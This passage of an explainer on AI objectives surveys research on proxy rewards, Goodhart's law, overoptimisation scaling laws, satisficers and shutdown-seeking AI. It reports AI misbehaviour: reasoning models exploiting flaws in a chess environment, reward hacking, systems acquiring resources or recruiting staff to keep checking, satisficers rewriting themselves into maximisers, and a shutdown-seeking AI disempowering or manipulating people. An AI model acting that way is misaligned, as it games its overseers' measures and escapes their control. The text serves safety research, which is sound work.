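With p = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the KL divergence is 2.33 bits. Swapping the coins gives 0.92 bits, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

The bound also depends on *attainability*. The attainability of an outcome is the probability that a capable agent can bring it about if it tries, averaged over the environments in which the agent might find itself. Let a be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. According to Theorem 1 of Marklund and colleagues, a proxy that keeps expected true value at V† or above must satisfy

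bits about the true objective ≥ KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2) / a

where the two values play the part of the coins' probabilities.

The division by a reflects the need to plan for many possible situations. Suppose someone writes a shopping list without knowing what the shop sells. If each item has a one in a thousand chance of being in stock, the list needs about a thousand acceptable items before the shopper can expect to find one. Similarly, designers who fix the proxy before the agent has learned about its environment don't know which good outcomes will be within reach. The proxy has to rank a good outcome first in each possible situation, and every situation adds to the information it needs.

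If the threshold is 0.5 and the lower baseline, V̄ + σ̄/2, is 0.01, the KL factor in the bound is 2.33 bits.

| Attainability of the most attainable outcome | Minimum information | As computer storage |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 2.33 bits | less than one byte |
| One in a thousand | 2,330 bits | 291 bytes |
| One in a million | 2.3 million bits | 0.29 megabytes |
| One in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits | 0.29 terabytes |

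If designers convey what they want by choosing between pairs of outcomes, each choice provides at most one bit of information. A large company could collect 2.3 million choices, but collecting 2.3 trillion would require nearly 300 from every person alive.

Almost all of this growth comes from attainability. If the lower baseline falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the KL factor rises only from 2.33 to 3.98 bits. So the theorem alone does not show that a safe objective is impossibly long; someone also has to show that even the most attainable outcome is extremely hard to attain.

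For the grid, Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers. An outcome there is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But in their own simplified calculation, the KL factor depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long each one takes to write out. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, fewer than seven bits are enough to pick out a safe one, however long the record is. The KL factor approaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are extremely rare. They may be, since most conceivable records are gibberish, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

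### When similar outcomes have similar value

Theorem 1 also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Knowing that a blackout on Monday is bad would then give no information about whether a blackout on Tuesday is bad. Marklund and colleagues recognise this as a limitation, and in Theorem 2 they allow an extreme form of generalisation. They divide the outcomes into cells, where all outcomes in a cell have the same true reward and the rewards of different cells are independent. The bound has the same form, but a is now the attainability of the most attainable cell.

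This could lower the bound enormously or not at all. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each attainable in one environment in a million. If they are all attainable in the same environments, the cell as a whole is also attainable in one environment in a million, and the bound stays at 2.3 million bits. If they are attainable independently, the agent can reach at least one of them in about 63 per cent of environments, and the bound falls to 3.7 bits.

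Marklund and colleagues doubt that generalisation helps much, because they expect similar outcomes to be about equally attainable. They analyse a deterministic environment in which an agent that can bring about one outcome in a cell can bring about all of them. Under that assumption, the bound does not change.

Real cells may behave quite differently. For example, a cell might contain all the records of a good year on the grid that differ only in the second at which some technician logs in, since people value these records equally. Nobody could produce a particular one on purpose, but the grid's managers produce one of them in every good year. The cell is therefore far easier to attain than any single record in it, and the bound shrinks accordingly.

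One reply is that a cell has to be uniform in everything people care about. "A year without a blackout" is not a proper cell, because it includes years in which the agent disabled the safety limits and avoided a blackout by luck. Designers may have to divide outcomes so finely that each cell is again hard to reach. The disagreement is therefore about whether designers can describe, before they know the environment, a class of outcomes that are all acceptable and that can be reached in almost any environment. If they can, this theorem gives no reason to think that a safe objective must be long.

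The proof also assumes that the true reward is independent of what is attainable. This assumption is doubtful wherever the present state of the world is both fairly easy to preserve and much better than a random rearrangement of it.

### Harmful proxies that pass a test

Instead of counting bits, designers could compare the proxy with the true objective in a sample of states and deploy the system only if the two agree closely enough. Cross and colleagues examine what such a test can exclude, in part through their analysis of proxies that include every attribute but trade them off badly. In two further models, the test limits how often the proxy may be wrong.

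They call a proxy *catastrophic* if optimising it ever harder brings expected true value down to the lowest possible level. This must hold for every method of optimisation and every starting distribution that gives all states a nonzero probability.

The first model has a finite number of states, |X|, and values between 0 and 1. A proxy passes the test if it differs from true value in at most a fraction β of the states. Theorem 4.1 covers the case in which true value varies but no state has a true value of 1. A catastrophic proxy can then pass if and only if β ≥ 1/|X|, so the test is unsafe if it tolerates an error in even one state. Cross and colleagues prove this with a proxy that matches true value everywhere except in the worst state, which it scores as 1.

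In one illustration of the theorem, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. Both trains can safely go straight on. An unnecessary turn causes a delay, and if both trains turn, they collide.

| Setting of the switches | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
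| Both trains turn and collide | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right in three of the four states, but an agent that maximises it still causes the crash. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 possible states, so a test that rules out every catastrophic proxy must allow fewer than one error in about a million states, which in effect requires the designers to get every state right.

Perfect states make it easier for the test to rule out catastrophic proxies. By Theorem 4.2, if true value takes at least three different levels and N states are perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass if and only if β ≥ (N + 1)/|X|. If a proxy gives even one perfect state its full score, the system might settle there, so a catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about every perfect state as well as the worst one. At the junction, if letting both trains go straight were worth 1 instead of 0.9, the test could tolerate any error rate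 below a half, instead of only those below a quarter.

With 20 switches and half of the settings perfect, a catastrophic proxy would have to be wrong about more than half of all settings. This is only partly reassuring, because a proxy could rate all 524,288 perfect settings correctly and still give a crash the top score. A system that chooses at random, with equal probability, among the top-scoring settings would then cause the crash about once in 524,289 choices, while a system that always settles on one particular top-scoring setting might settle on the crash. Having many perfect settings can make a crash less likely, but it doesn't rule one out. It also helps only if those settings get the top score, because a system that maximizes the score will choose a crash rated 1 over any number of good settings rated 0.9.

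### Tests that allow small differences

The second model of Cross and colleagues has infinitely many states, each a point in an n-dimensional cube. A world consisting of a fixed number of atoms in a box might be modeled this way. True value and the proxy vary continuously, and each reaches both 0 and 1 somewhere. Testers sample states from a chosen probability density, and a proxy passes if the probability that it differs from true value by more than α is below β. By Theorem 5.1, for every test of this kind, some catastrophic proxy passes, however small α and β are, as long as both are above zero.

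The proof adds a narrow spike to the true value function at its lowest point, so that the worst state scores 1. Perfect states don't prevent this, because a proxy can rate all of them below 1 by less than α, a difference too small to count in the test. The same method would work at the junction if the testers ignored small errors there.

If the spike occupies a millionth of the space, a thousand uniformly random samples have only about a one in a thousand chance of hitting it. A powerful optimiser searches for the highest score, so it is likely to find the spike. In a space with many dimensions, the spike can be this small without being narrow. For example, a region that covers half the range in each of 20 dimensions fills about a millionth of the space.

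Testers can't solve the problem by checking the worst state every time. If there is a single worst state and they check only that one, no proxy that passes can bring true value down to its minimum. But for any level above the minimum, however close, some proxy that passes will still bring true value down to that level.

A limit on the error in every state would rule out the worst cases, as it would for tradeoff proxies. But Cross argues in *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, a post about the research, that nobody could feasibly guarantee such a limit, because a tiny local change in either function can greatly alter the largest error.

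These theorems, too, show that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues describe their spike as not particularly natural, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Any estimate of the danger that assumes training tends to produce simple functions depends on the language used to describe the functions, and Cross notes that the choice of language can make a catastrophe arbitrarily likely or unlikely.

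### Where a guarantee is still possible

These results show that designers who know the true objective only roughly cannot certify in general that a proxy is safe. They cannot guarantee that it ranks all policies correctly, and they cannot rule out by sampling states that maximizing it would be disastrous. Marklund and colleagues add that specifying a proxy for outcomes in advance may require a prohibitive amount of information if no acceptable class of outcomes can be reliably reached.

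Designers can try to change each of those conditions. They can limit optimisation pressure, and Marklund and colleagues prove that with the right limit even a proxy containing very little information can do better than the contemporary value. They can also let the agent ask questions and revise the proxy as it learns about its environment, which removes much of the need for a contingency plan. The theorem does not cover objectives that judge actions directly, such as imitating what people do. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned reward functions to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deployment. Designers would then have to vouch for one policy instead of everything the objective might lead to.

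Some very limited objectives may also be easier to specify than human values as a whole. *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* reports a separate formal result that aligning a system to all human values is intractable, and that reward hacking is inevitable when the state space is large and agents are bounded. The main lower bound does not apply to a narrow set of objectives, including a form of corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off.

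At the railway junction, a physical limit could serve the same purpose as the clinic's 25-hour law. Suppose engineers install a mechanical lock that prevents both switches from being set to turn at the same time, and that the agent cannot bypass. To do this, they only need to know that two turning trains collide. With the lock in place, the faulty proxy in the table leads the agent to send both trains straight on, which has a true value of 0.9. Another proxy might overrate a different setting, but the true value would still be at least 0.4.

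## How far a proxy can be pushed before results get worse

The lock at the railway junction makes a faulty proxy safe by removing one action. Designers can instead leave every action available and limit the optimisation pressure, λ, which is how hard the system searches for a high score. Many researchers expect that increasing the pressure will raise true value to a peak and then lower it, as happened in the clinic. This is a version of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If designers knew where the peak was, they could stop increasing the pressure at that point.

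### A little pressure and a little information

Marklund and colleagues prove that some pressure can be useful even when the proxy contains hardly any information about the true objective, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Here the reference distribution P₀ picks at random among the best policies that use no information, so its expected value is the contemporary value V₀. If, in at least some possible cases, some of these policies have higher true value than others, then for any amount of information above zero there is a proxy with no more than that amount and a pressure λ > 0 at which expected true value exceeds V₀.

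The proxy in the proof is the true reward, scaled down by a small factor η, plus random noise. At very low pressure, each policy gains or loses probability in proportion to how far its proxy score lies above or below the average. The noise helps good and bad policies equally often, so it cancels out on average, leaving only the scaled-down true reward. True value therefore starts to rise at a rate of η times the expected variance of true value among the reference policies.

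The gain can be tiny. If there are two policies, worth 0.4 and 0.6, and η is 0.1, true value at first rises by 0.001 for each unit of λ. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a system under unlimited pressure picks the better policy in 50.6 per cent of cases and gains about 0.001 in total. More pressure never does harm in this example, but the proof covers only the first small step away from zero pressure, so it can't show that a peak exists or where it is. The proof also doesn't apply to every proxy, because one that ranks the reference policies backwards lowers true value from the start.

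### Why true value turns down

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) offer a geometric explanation of the peak. Like Skalse and colleagues, they work with a policy's visit counts. All achievable visit counts form a solid shape with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never randomise. The researchers measure the mismatch between a proxy and the true reward by the angle between the directions in which the two rise fastest.

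In a two-dimensional version, a walker in a walled field measures her success by how far north she gets, but she really wants to go 40 degrees east of north. In the open field she walks due north, and each metre takes her 0.77 metres in the direction she wants. Then she meets a wall that runs 60 degrees west of north. If she follows it, each metre still takes her half a metre further north, but it also sets her back 0.17 metres in the direction she wants.

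Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to follow a similar path, straight through the interior at first and then along the faces. As long as the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees, true reward rises until the path meets the first face. At each new face, the path changes direction, the proxy rises more slowly, and true reward may start to fall. A fall is less likely if the angle is small.

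Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy harder eventually reduces true reward. They used small simulated environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, random environments of up to 512 states and branching trees. For each environment they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by blending in increasing amounts of the other. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, true reward peaked and then fell as optimisation pressure increased. In the rest, full pressure gave at least as much true reward as any weaker setting. These shares depend on how the environments and rewards were sampled, so they are not estimates for the objectives that engineers write, but they do show that pushing a wrong proxy harder often never starts to reduce true reward.

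### A rule for stopping early

Suppose the walker does not know exactly where she wants to go, but is sure that it lies within 40 degrees of north. Any path within 50 degrees of north must then bring her closer. Such a path takes her at least 0.64 metres north for every metre she walks, since cos 50° ≈ 0.64. Following the wall takes her only 0.5 metres north per metre and could lead her away from her destination, so she should stop when she reaches the wall.

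Karwowski and colleagues prove a general version of this rule. Let θ be an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop at the first step for which

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance between old and new visit counts) < sin θ × (steepest possible rate of gain)

If θ is 10 degrees, training can continue until the rate of gain falls to 17 per cent of its maximum. It must stop at 50 per cent if θ is 30 degrees, and at 87 per cent if θ is 60 degrees. When the rate of gain never increases along the path, as on the steepest path, stopping at this point gives the best worst-case result over all true rewards within θ of the proxy. Designers can apply the rule during training because it requires the proxy, the system's behaviour and θ, but no measurements of true value.

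The rule is deliberately pessimistic. If the wall ran 60 degrees *east* of north, each metre along it would bring the walker 0.94 metres closer, but the rule would still stop her because she would again move only 0.5 metres north. In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline, but using it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early can yield less true reward than unrestricted optimisation, and they recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

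The stopping rule depends on θ, the assumed limit on the angle between the proxy and true reward functions. If θ is too large, training stops sooner than necessary but remains safe. If it is too small, the decline can be as bad as without any rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from expensive checks such as expert judgement. In their experiments, they generated both reward functions themselves, which real designers cannot do.

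The angle also has to stay the same, as it does in the paper's model, where true reward is a fixed weighted sum of visit counts. In the clinic, follow-up becomes more valuable as it becomes scarcer, so the angle between the proxy's direction and the direction of fastest improvement grows from 14 degrees at the start to 45 degrees at the even split. A manager who relied on the angle from the first day would have carried on too long.

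### Rare options with enormous errors

A mostly accurate proxy overrates a few options, like the spike that sampling tests miss, and these matter more as optimization pressure increases. How much they matter depends on how much rarer large errors are than small ones. An error is *light-tailed* if its probability falls at least exponentially with its size, and *heavy-tailed* if it falls more slowly.

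*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines systems with a KL penalty for departing from a base model. If the proxy's error is light-tailed, the best policies achieve arbitrarily high true value as designers relax the penalty. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy score but no more true value than the base model.

A calculation shows why the penalty fails. If the base model's chance of an error larger than x is 1/x², a heavy tail, it makes an error of more than a million once in a trillion responses. Suppose another policy makes such an error once in a thousand responses and otherwise behaves like the base model. This policy's average proxy score is at least 1,000 higher, but its KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.02 (using natural logarithms, as in the rest of this section), so the penalty is negligible. If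 the chance of an error larger than x were e⁻ˣ instead, the same policy would have a divergence of about 1,000, and a penalty of one point per unit of divergence would cancel the gain.

The word "catastrophic" is slightly misleading, since the result is about policies that do no better than the base model, not ones that do great harm. Kwa and colleagues also searched existing reward models for extreme scores and found the scores consistent with light tails. However, they point out that heavy tails are common in real-world quantities, so future sources of reward may have them.

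With light tails, more pressure may keep improving results indefinitely. Suppose true value and error are independent and both follow the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, half of any high score is then true value, so the proxy overstates high-scoring options by a factor of about two. Even so, average true value keeps rising as selection gets stricter, without ever reaching a peak. It is 1.9 for the top 1 per cent of options by proxy score and 2.8 for the top 0.01 per cent.

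### Can anyone know the limit beforehand?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that developers of general-purpose AI should not expect a proxy to remain useful under strong optimisation. It relies on theorems by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and by Majka and El-Mhamdi, which compare the tail of the proxy's error with the tail of true value. If true value has the heavier tail, optimising the proxy remains useful. As the error's tail becomes relatively heavier, the correlation between proxy and true value among the top-scoring options shrinks towards zero and then becomes negative. Further optimisation then lowers true value, in some cases without limit.

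*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that the worst of these cases is a plausible default, because a proxy leaves many dimensions of human preferences unconstrained and the error can grow along any of them. Nobody can write down the true objective, so nobody can know the tail of the error distribution or predict the point where more optimisation starts to make results worse. The paper concludes that developers need to limit optimisation itself.

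The theorems cover only particular families of distributions, as the paper acknowledges. Optimisation can also still be useful when the correlation between proxy and true value shrinks, although the paper suggests otherwise. In the example with two normal distributions, the correlation falls from 0.71 among all options to 0.30 among the top 1 per cent and 0.22 among the top 0.01 per cent, but average true value keeps rising.

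Having many unconstrained dimensions isn't enough to produce a heavy tail. The sum of many small, independent errors tends towards a normal distribution, which has a light tail. A heavy tail requires that a few errors can dominate the rest, as a serious loophole would. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of heavy tails in the reward models they measured. But that doesn't rule them out in future models, so they remain a reasonable worry even if the paper hasn't shown that they are the default.

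People can judge a sample of a system's outputs without being able to write down their values, and enough judgements will show roughly where average quality peaks. The claim that nobody can locate the breaking point is therefore too strong for averages. It is about right for rare disasters, because a sample contains very little information about errors that occur once in a billion cases. This is also a problem for the paper's remedy of stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity. Stopping early is supposed to leave a safety margin, but nobody can tell how large the margin is without some idea of where the danger begins.

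### Measurements in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Human judging would have required a very large number of labels, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people to supply the preferences for training proxy reward models. They then optimised language models against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, too much optimisation eventually lowered the gold score.

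Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The formula for the gold score under reinforcement learning is

R(d) = d · (α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the size of the proxy reward model and of its training set. Larger reward models and more data made the decline less pronounced.

Under this formula, the gain peaks at d* = e^(α/β − 1). Stopping at half that distance gives 85 per cent of the maximum gain, while going twice as far gives only 61 per cent. At 2.7 times the peak distance, the gain is zero. Stopping somewhat too early is therefore better than overshooting by the same factor.

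If the formula holds and engineers can measure true value along the way, they can also predict the peak before they reach it, because R(d)/d falls along a straight line when plotted against log d. For example, if the gain is 1.00 at d = 1 and 1.31 at d = 2, the peak should be at about d = 2.7. If the second measurement is 5 per cent too high, the predicted peak moves to about d = 3.3, but stopping there would still achieve 98 per cent of the maximum gain.

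The exact shape of the curve is less certain. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. They measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts and found that the same formula fitted well, but that a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well. A quadratic that starts at zero loses its entire gain at twice the peak distance, while the original formula loses it at 2.7 times, so the data do not show how fast quality falls after the peak. They also added a correction for answer length to the training objective, which did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

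Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, proposes one. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answer pairs, made by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 answers and recorded how the gold score changed as the proxy chose from more and more of them.

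The highest gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 57.1 per cent for a straight line. Log M without the square root fit almost as well, at 99.0 per cent. The pattern also held, though slightly less closely, when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, 500 times as much data would increase it by only about 40 per cent.

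The paper also derives a limit that designers can set before the system runs. This KL budget should grow in line with log(pM), where p is the fraction of possible answers relevant to a given prompt and M is the amount of data. In best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is approximately log n − 1, so twice as much data justifies choosing from about twice as many answers. A larger budget risks over-optimisation, while a smaller one doesn't make full use of the data.

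This partly answers the claim that nobody can set a limit in advance. It relies on a model in which true rewards follow a normal distribution, a favourable assumption about tails. Designers would also have to guess p, which is a stylised quantity. The experiments used the gold model to locate each peak, and they did not test human preferences or train a policy.

In the theoretical model, pushing a proxy beyond the budget does not always make results worse. If the proxy equals the average true reward given the data, pushing it further neither helps nor harms. The decline therefore comes from proxies that make poor use of their data, not from scarce data alone. Better estimation can reduce the decline, as pessimistic scoring and combining several reward models did in earlier work that the paper cites.

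All three studies use a model as the judge, so an answer that both the proxy and the judge wrongly rate highly counts as an improvement. The studies also measure the quality of single answers, where pushing the proxy too far produces a bad answer and somebody can simply push it less.

### Whether a decline gives warning

In the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, gains shrink before they turn into losses, so people who measure true value regularly can tell that the peak is near. The walker in the walled field gets no such warning. She approaches her goal at a constant rate until she reaches the wall, then immediately starts moving away from her goal. The first sign is that her progress north drops from 1 metre per metre walked to 0.5, which is why Karwowski and colleagues base their rule on the proxy's rate of gain.

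Loopholes can make the change even sharper. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built proxy rewards by hand for several environments, and Karwowski and colleagues report that most of them led to reward hacking. Suppose one answer in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the proxy, receives the highest possible score and has a true value of −10. If no candidate exploits the flaw, the true value of the chosen answer rises by 1 each time the number of candidates grows tenfold.

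| Number of candidate answers | Chance that the system returns an exploit | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.88 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.76 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −4.85 |

An engineer who looks only at the average sees a slight dip at 1,000 candidates, which could easily be noise, and then a collapse. Reading individual answers can reveal the problem earlier. A hundred trials with 100 candidates each have a 63 per cent chance of turning up at least one exploit, while the average is still rising. But if exploits were a thousand times rarer, the same hundred trials would have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of turning one up, and the average would still collapse when the number of candidates became large enough.

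This example assumes a small, fixed probability that the exploit is available. A more capable system may find an exploit it previously could not, or use one only when the task becomes hard. *Take Goodhart Seriously* describes an experiment in which the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 had to win against a chess engine. They often exploited flaws in the chess environment after inferring that the engine was too strong to beat by legal play. Tests against weak opponents might well have shown only ordinary chess.

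Increasing the optimization pressure on a proxy gradually and checking the results works when harmful options already appear at lower pressure, often enough for people to notice them, and when people can undo the damage they find. Both conditions usually hold for a model that answers questions one at a time. They are much less likely to hold for an agent that keeps gaining new abilities or can take irreversible actions, because its first visible failure may already be a serious one.

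## Goals that can be finished

Designers have to worry about how hard a system pursues its goal because more effort usually keeps raising its score. A bounded goal does not always remove that incentive. A factory control system that has to make as many paperclips as possible can always use more steel. One that has to make ten million can still gain by carrying on after the last clip if it maximises its expected score, even though it seems to have no further use for steel.

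### Checking without end

Suppose the score is 1 if at least ten million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. The expected score is then the system's estimate of the probability that they exist. This estimate can approach 1 but never reach it, because a counter may have stuck or a camera may have failed. If the system is 99 per cent sure that it has finished, a check that raises its confidence to 99.9 per cent adds 0.009 to the expected score. The next check adds less, but still more than zero. If checking carries no penalty, the system can always raise its expected score by checking again, or by making spare clips in case it has miscounted.

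Bostrom raised this problem in *Superintelligence*. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, call it *entrenchment* and derive it by assuming that the system maximises expected score, gives every possible event a probability above zero, and is scored only on whether it at least reaches the goal. They expect such a system to keep using up resources until it competes with people for them.

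An AI may keep working on a goal even when the goal is limited to one place and has a deadline. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* illustrates this with the cartoon in which a sorcerer's apprentice orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron. If the broomstick scores 1 when the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full by 1 pm, it still floods the workshop, because each extra bucket slightly raises the probability that the cauldron is full enough. Asking for *exactly* a thousand paperclips removes the reason to make spares, but Goldstein and Robinson point out that the system may still keep recounting them.

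The system does stop if checking has a price. Suppose each check costs 0.001 and cuts the remaining doubt tenfold.

| Doubt before the check | Doubt after | Gain in expected score | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.009 | +0.008 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.0009 | −0.0001 |
| 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.00009 | −0.00091 |

The system makes one more check and stops. The penalty for each check doesn't have to be accurate. If it were a hundred times smaller, the system would make three checks instead of one. Removing all the remaining doubt is worth only 0.01, so the system will never incur more than that in total penalties, however small each one is, whereas an unlimited paperclip goal has no such cap.

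However, the cap applies only to things that the cost term includes. If the term covers electricity and steel but not the warehouse staff's time, the system can make the staff recount the clips every night for years, because each recount raises the expected score and incurs no penalty. Designers can therefore get the size of a penalty badly wrong without much harm, but leaving one out altogether can be disastrous. They need a penalty for everything the system might use up or damage, which is close to the list of attributes that a simple objective was supposed to make unnecessary.

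Drastic checks can also backfire. Suppose the order is for ten million clips *every year*. Seizing a city's computers to recheck this year's count might remove a one in a billion chance that the count is wrong. If there is a one in a million chance that people respond by closing the factory for good, the seizure lowers the system's expected score. This protects against the most absurd checks, but a recurring goal also gives the system a new reason to resist people who might close the factory anyway.

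### Satisficers

A *satisficer* is an agent that accepts any option whose expected score reaches a set threshold. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong gives the example of an agent that scores one point per paperclip and has a threshold of 9. It can stop once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten paperclips.

The threshold has to apply to the *expected* score. The cauldron already has a threshold for the outcome, since anything above 90 per cent full counts as success, but the broomstick still maximises the probability of success. Arbital changes the rule so that the broomstick accepts any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of filling the cauldron. Once a plan meets that threshold, more effort brings no improvement under the rule, so the broomstick can carry out the plan and finish.

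But a threshold does not exclude drastic plans. Suppose carrying a few buckets has a 97 per cent chance of success and flooding the workshop has a 99.9 per cent chance. Both plans pass, and the broomstick's choice depends on the order in which it considers them. Raising the threshold to 99 per cent makes matters worse, because then only the flood passes. Arbital adds that the rule covers only the state of the cauldron before 1 pm, so it allows the broomstick to destroy the world after that.

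Armstrong describes another plan that may meet the threshold, in which the satisficer turns itself into a maximiser of the same score. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected score, so if some strategy reaches the threshold, a maximiser with the same options should reach it too. For an agent that can rewrite its own program, this may be simpler than working out such a strategy. Building a separate maximiser to do the work would work just as well.

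"Satisficers want to become maximisers" shows that satisficers have no objection to becoming maximisers, which is a weaker claim than its title makes. An agent that accepts every adequate plan for filling a cauldron would also accept carrying buckets of water, which is much simpler than writing a new AI. The danger is greater when the task is hard, the agent tries short plans first, and "build something that maximises the score" is a short plan. Designers could forbid that plan, but they would also have to forbid its many variants.

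A satisficer may also contain maximisers from the start. Arbital warns that a limited top-level goal is not enough if a subprocess tries, for example, to improve memory efficiency "as far as possible". Filling the cauldron can be finished, but that subprocess's task can't, so it could go on acquiring hardware. Arbital therefore recommends that every subprocess have a limited goal. This may be stricter than necessary. A route planner that finds the shortest path to the well is also a maximiser, but it's harmless if it can only return a route. The requirement matters most for subprocesses that can act on the world or obtain resources.

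### Aiming for a range

A satisficer's goal sets a minimum but no maximum. If the clinic's scheduling system accepts any week with at least 60 hours for new patients, it may choose 99 hours and leave almost nothing for follow-up. If it must stay within a range of 60 to 70 hours, true value is at least 7.65, which is above the starting value of 7.38.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that aim for ranges of this kind. The user chooses one or more quantities and a region, called the *aspiration set*, in which their totals should lie. One example is to buy ten apples or oranges, in any combination, for at most one euro each. The agent only has to bring the expected totals into the aspiration set, and it does not try to maximise any of the quantities or combine them into a single score.

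At each step, the agent picks a candidate action freely, works out which totals would still be achievable afterwards, and sets the probabilities of taking it or another action so that the expected total stays on target. Suppose the target is an expected total of 10. After the candidate action, the agent can achieve any total from 12 to 20, and after another action, any total from 0 to 8. The agent takes each action with a probability of one half. Its target for the next step is then 12 after the first action or 8 after the second, which keeps the average at 10.

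Dima and colleagues prove that this method meets any achievable aspiration if the agent has a correct model of its environment, the environment has finitely many states, and the agent can never return to a state it has left. The calculation at each step does not get harder as the number of states grows. But preparation time for a task is proportional to the number of possible transitions between states, so the largest environments would require approximations.

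This solves the problem of endless checking, because no further check improves on a plan already in the region. It also partly answers Armstrong, because if the top of the range is below the highest achievable total, a maximiser of that total would overshoot if given the work. Even an agent that starts with only a minimum, like a satisficer, can later have targets strictly below the maximum.

The guarantee covers only averages across runs. A scheduling system that chose 31 hours in half of all weeks and 99 in the other half would average 65 hours, comfortably within the clinic's range, but the average true value would be 6.13, well below the starting level. Dima and colleagues therefore suggest preferring actions that keep the variance low.

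The quantities can also be probabilities of events. The sorcerer's apprentice could ask for at least a 95 per cent chance of a full cauldron and at most a 1 per cent chance of a flood. This guards against a flood only because he thought of it. For dangers that nobody has listed, Dima and colleagues suggest additional criteria, such as staying close to a default policy or avoiding states from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable. They advise against fully optimising these criteria, and suggest that the agent instead choose at random, favouring actions that do well on them. An adequate action chosen at random is unlikely to be unusual in a harmful way, and quantilizers are based on the same idea. The criteria are heuristics, and the proof doesn't show that they prevent harm.

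### A goal whose extreme is harmless

Goldstein and Robinson instead look for a goal that is safe even when an AI pursues it as hard as it can. They propose giving the AI a single final goal, its own shutdown. An AI that shut itself down immediately would be useless, so designers would put obstacles in the way and remove them once the AI had done some useful work.

The obstacles can also serve as tripwires. If designers are worried that the AI will learn to hack, they can lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a hacker could open. An AI that learned to hack would then open the safe and switch itself off. For a robot that should stay in one room, they can put the button just outside the locked door.

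Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing. Designers could define it as computing use below some threshold, and they could reward the AI during training whenever it presses a shutdown button. A shutdown goal also largely avoids endless checking. A system that has made a thousand paperclips can keep counting them, which is not possible for a system that has shut down. An AI with this goal cannot mistakenly believe that it has succeeded, since a system that is still forming beliefs has not shut down.

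The AI could still cause trouble before it shuts down. If it expects that a failed attempt would leave it unable to try again, it might first disempower the people who could stop it. Goldstein and Robinson think that making a reasonable attempt would be more reliable, because people might defeat an AI that fought them. This is plausible, but less so for an AI that people can't defeat.

Training could also produce a slightly different goal. An AI that learned to value pressing the button might disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. One that learned to maximise its number of shutdowns would have a reason to ensure that someone kept restarting it. Goldstein and Robinson also consider an AI that regards every similar system as part of itself and tries to destroy the world to ensure that all of them are off. The goal takes few words to state, but it depends on what counts as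 "itself" and as "off".

Nate Soares and colleagues objected more generally in 2015 that an AI with this goal would manipulate people into shutting it down. People normally switch off a machine that behaves dangerously, so dangerous behaviour becomes a way to reach the goal. The AI might then be unsafe, because it causes harm to get attention, or useless, because people keep having to shut it down.

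Goldstein and Robinson reply that this is a problem with the obstacles, which designers can correct after a fairly safe failure. If an AI that should draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures until someone turns it off, the designers can change the next version so that drawing animals is a better way to get shut down. For example, they could respond to bad behaviour with a slow shutdown that leaves the AI running with too little computing power to do anything. Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs only to test the development process, then building AIs with other goals for general use. That avoids manipulating users but gives up the tripwires.

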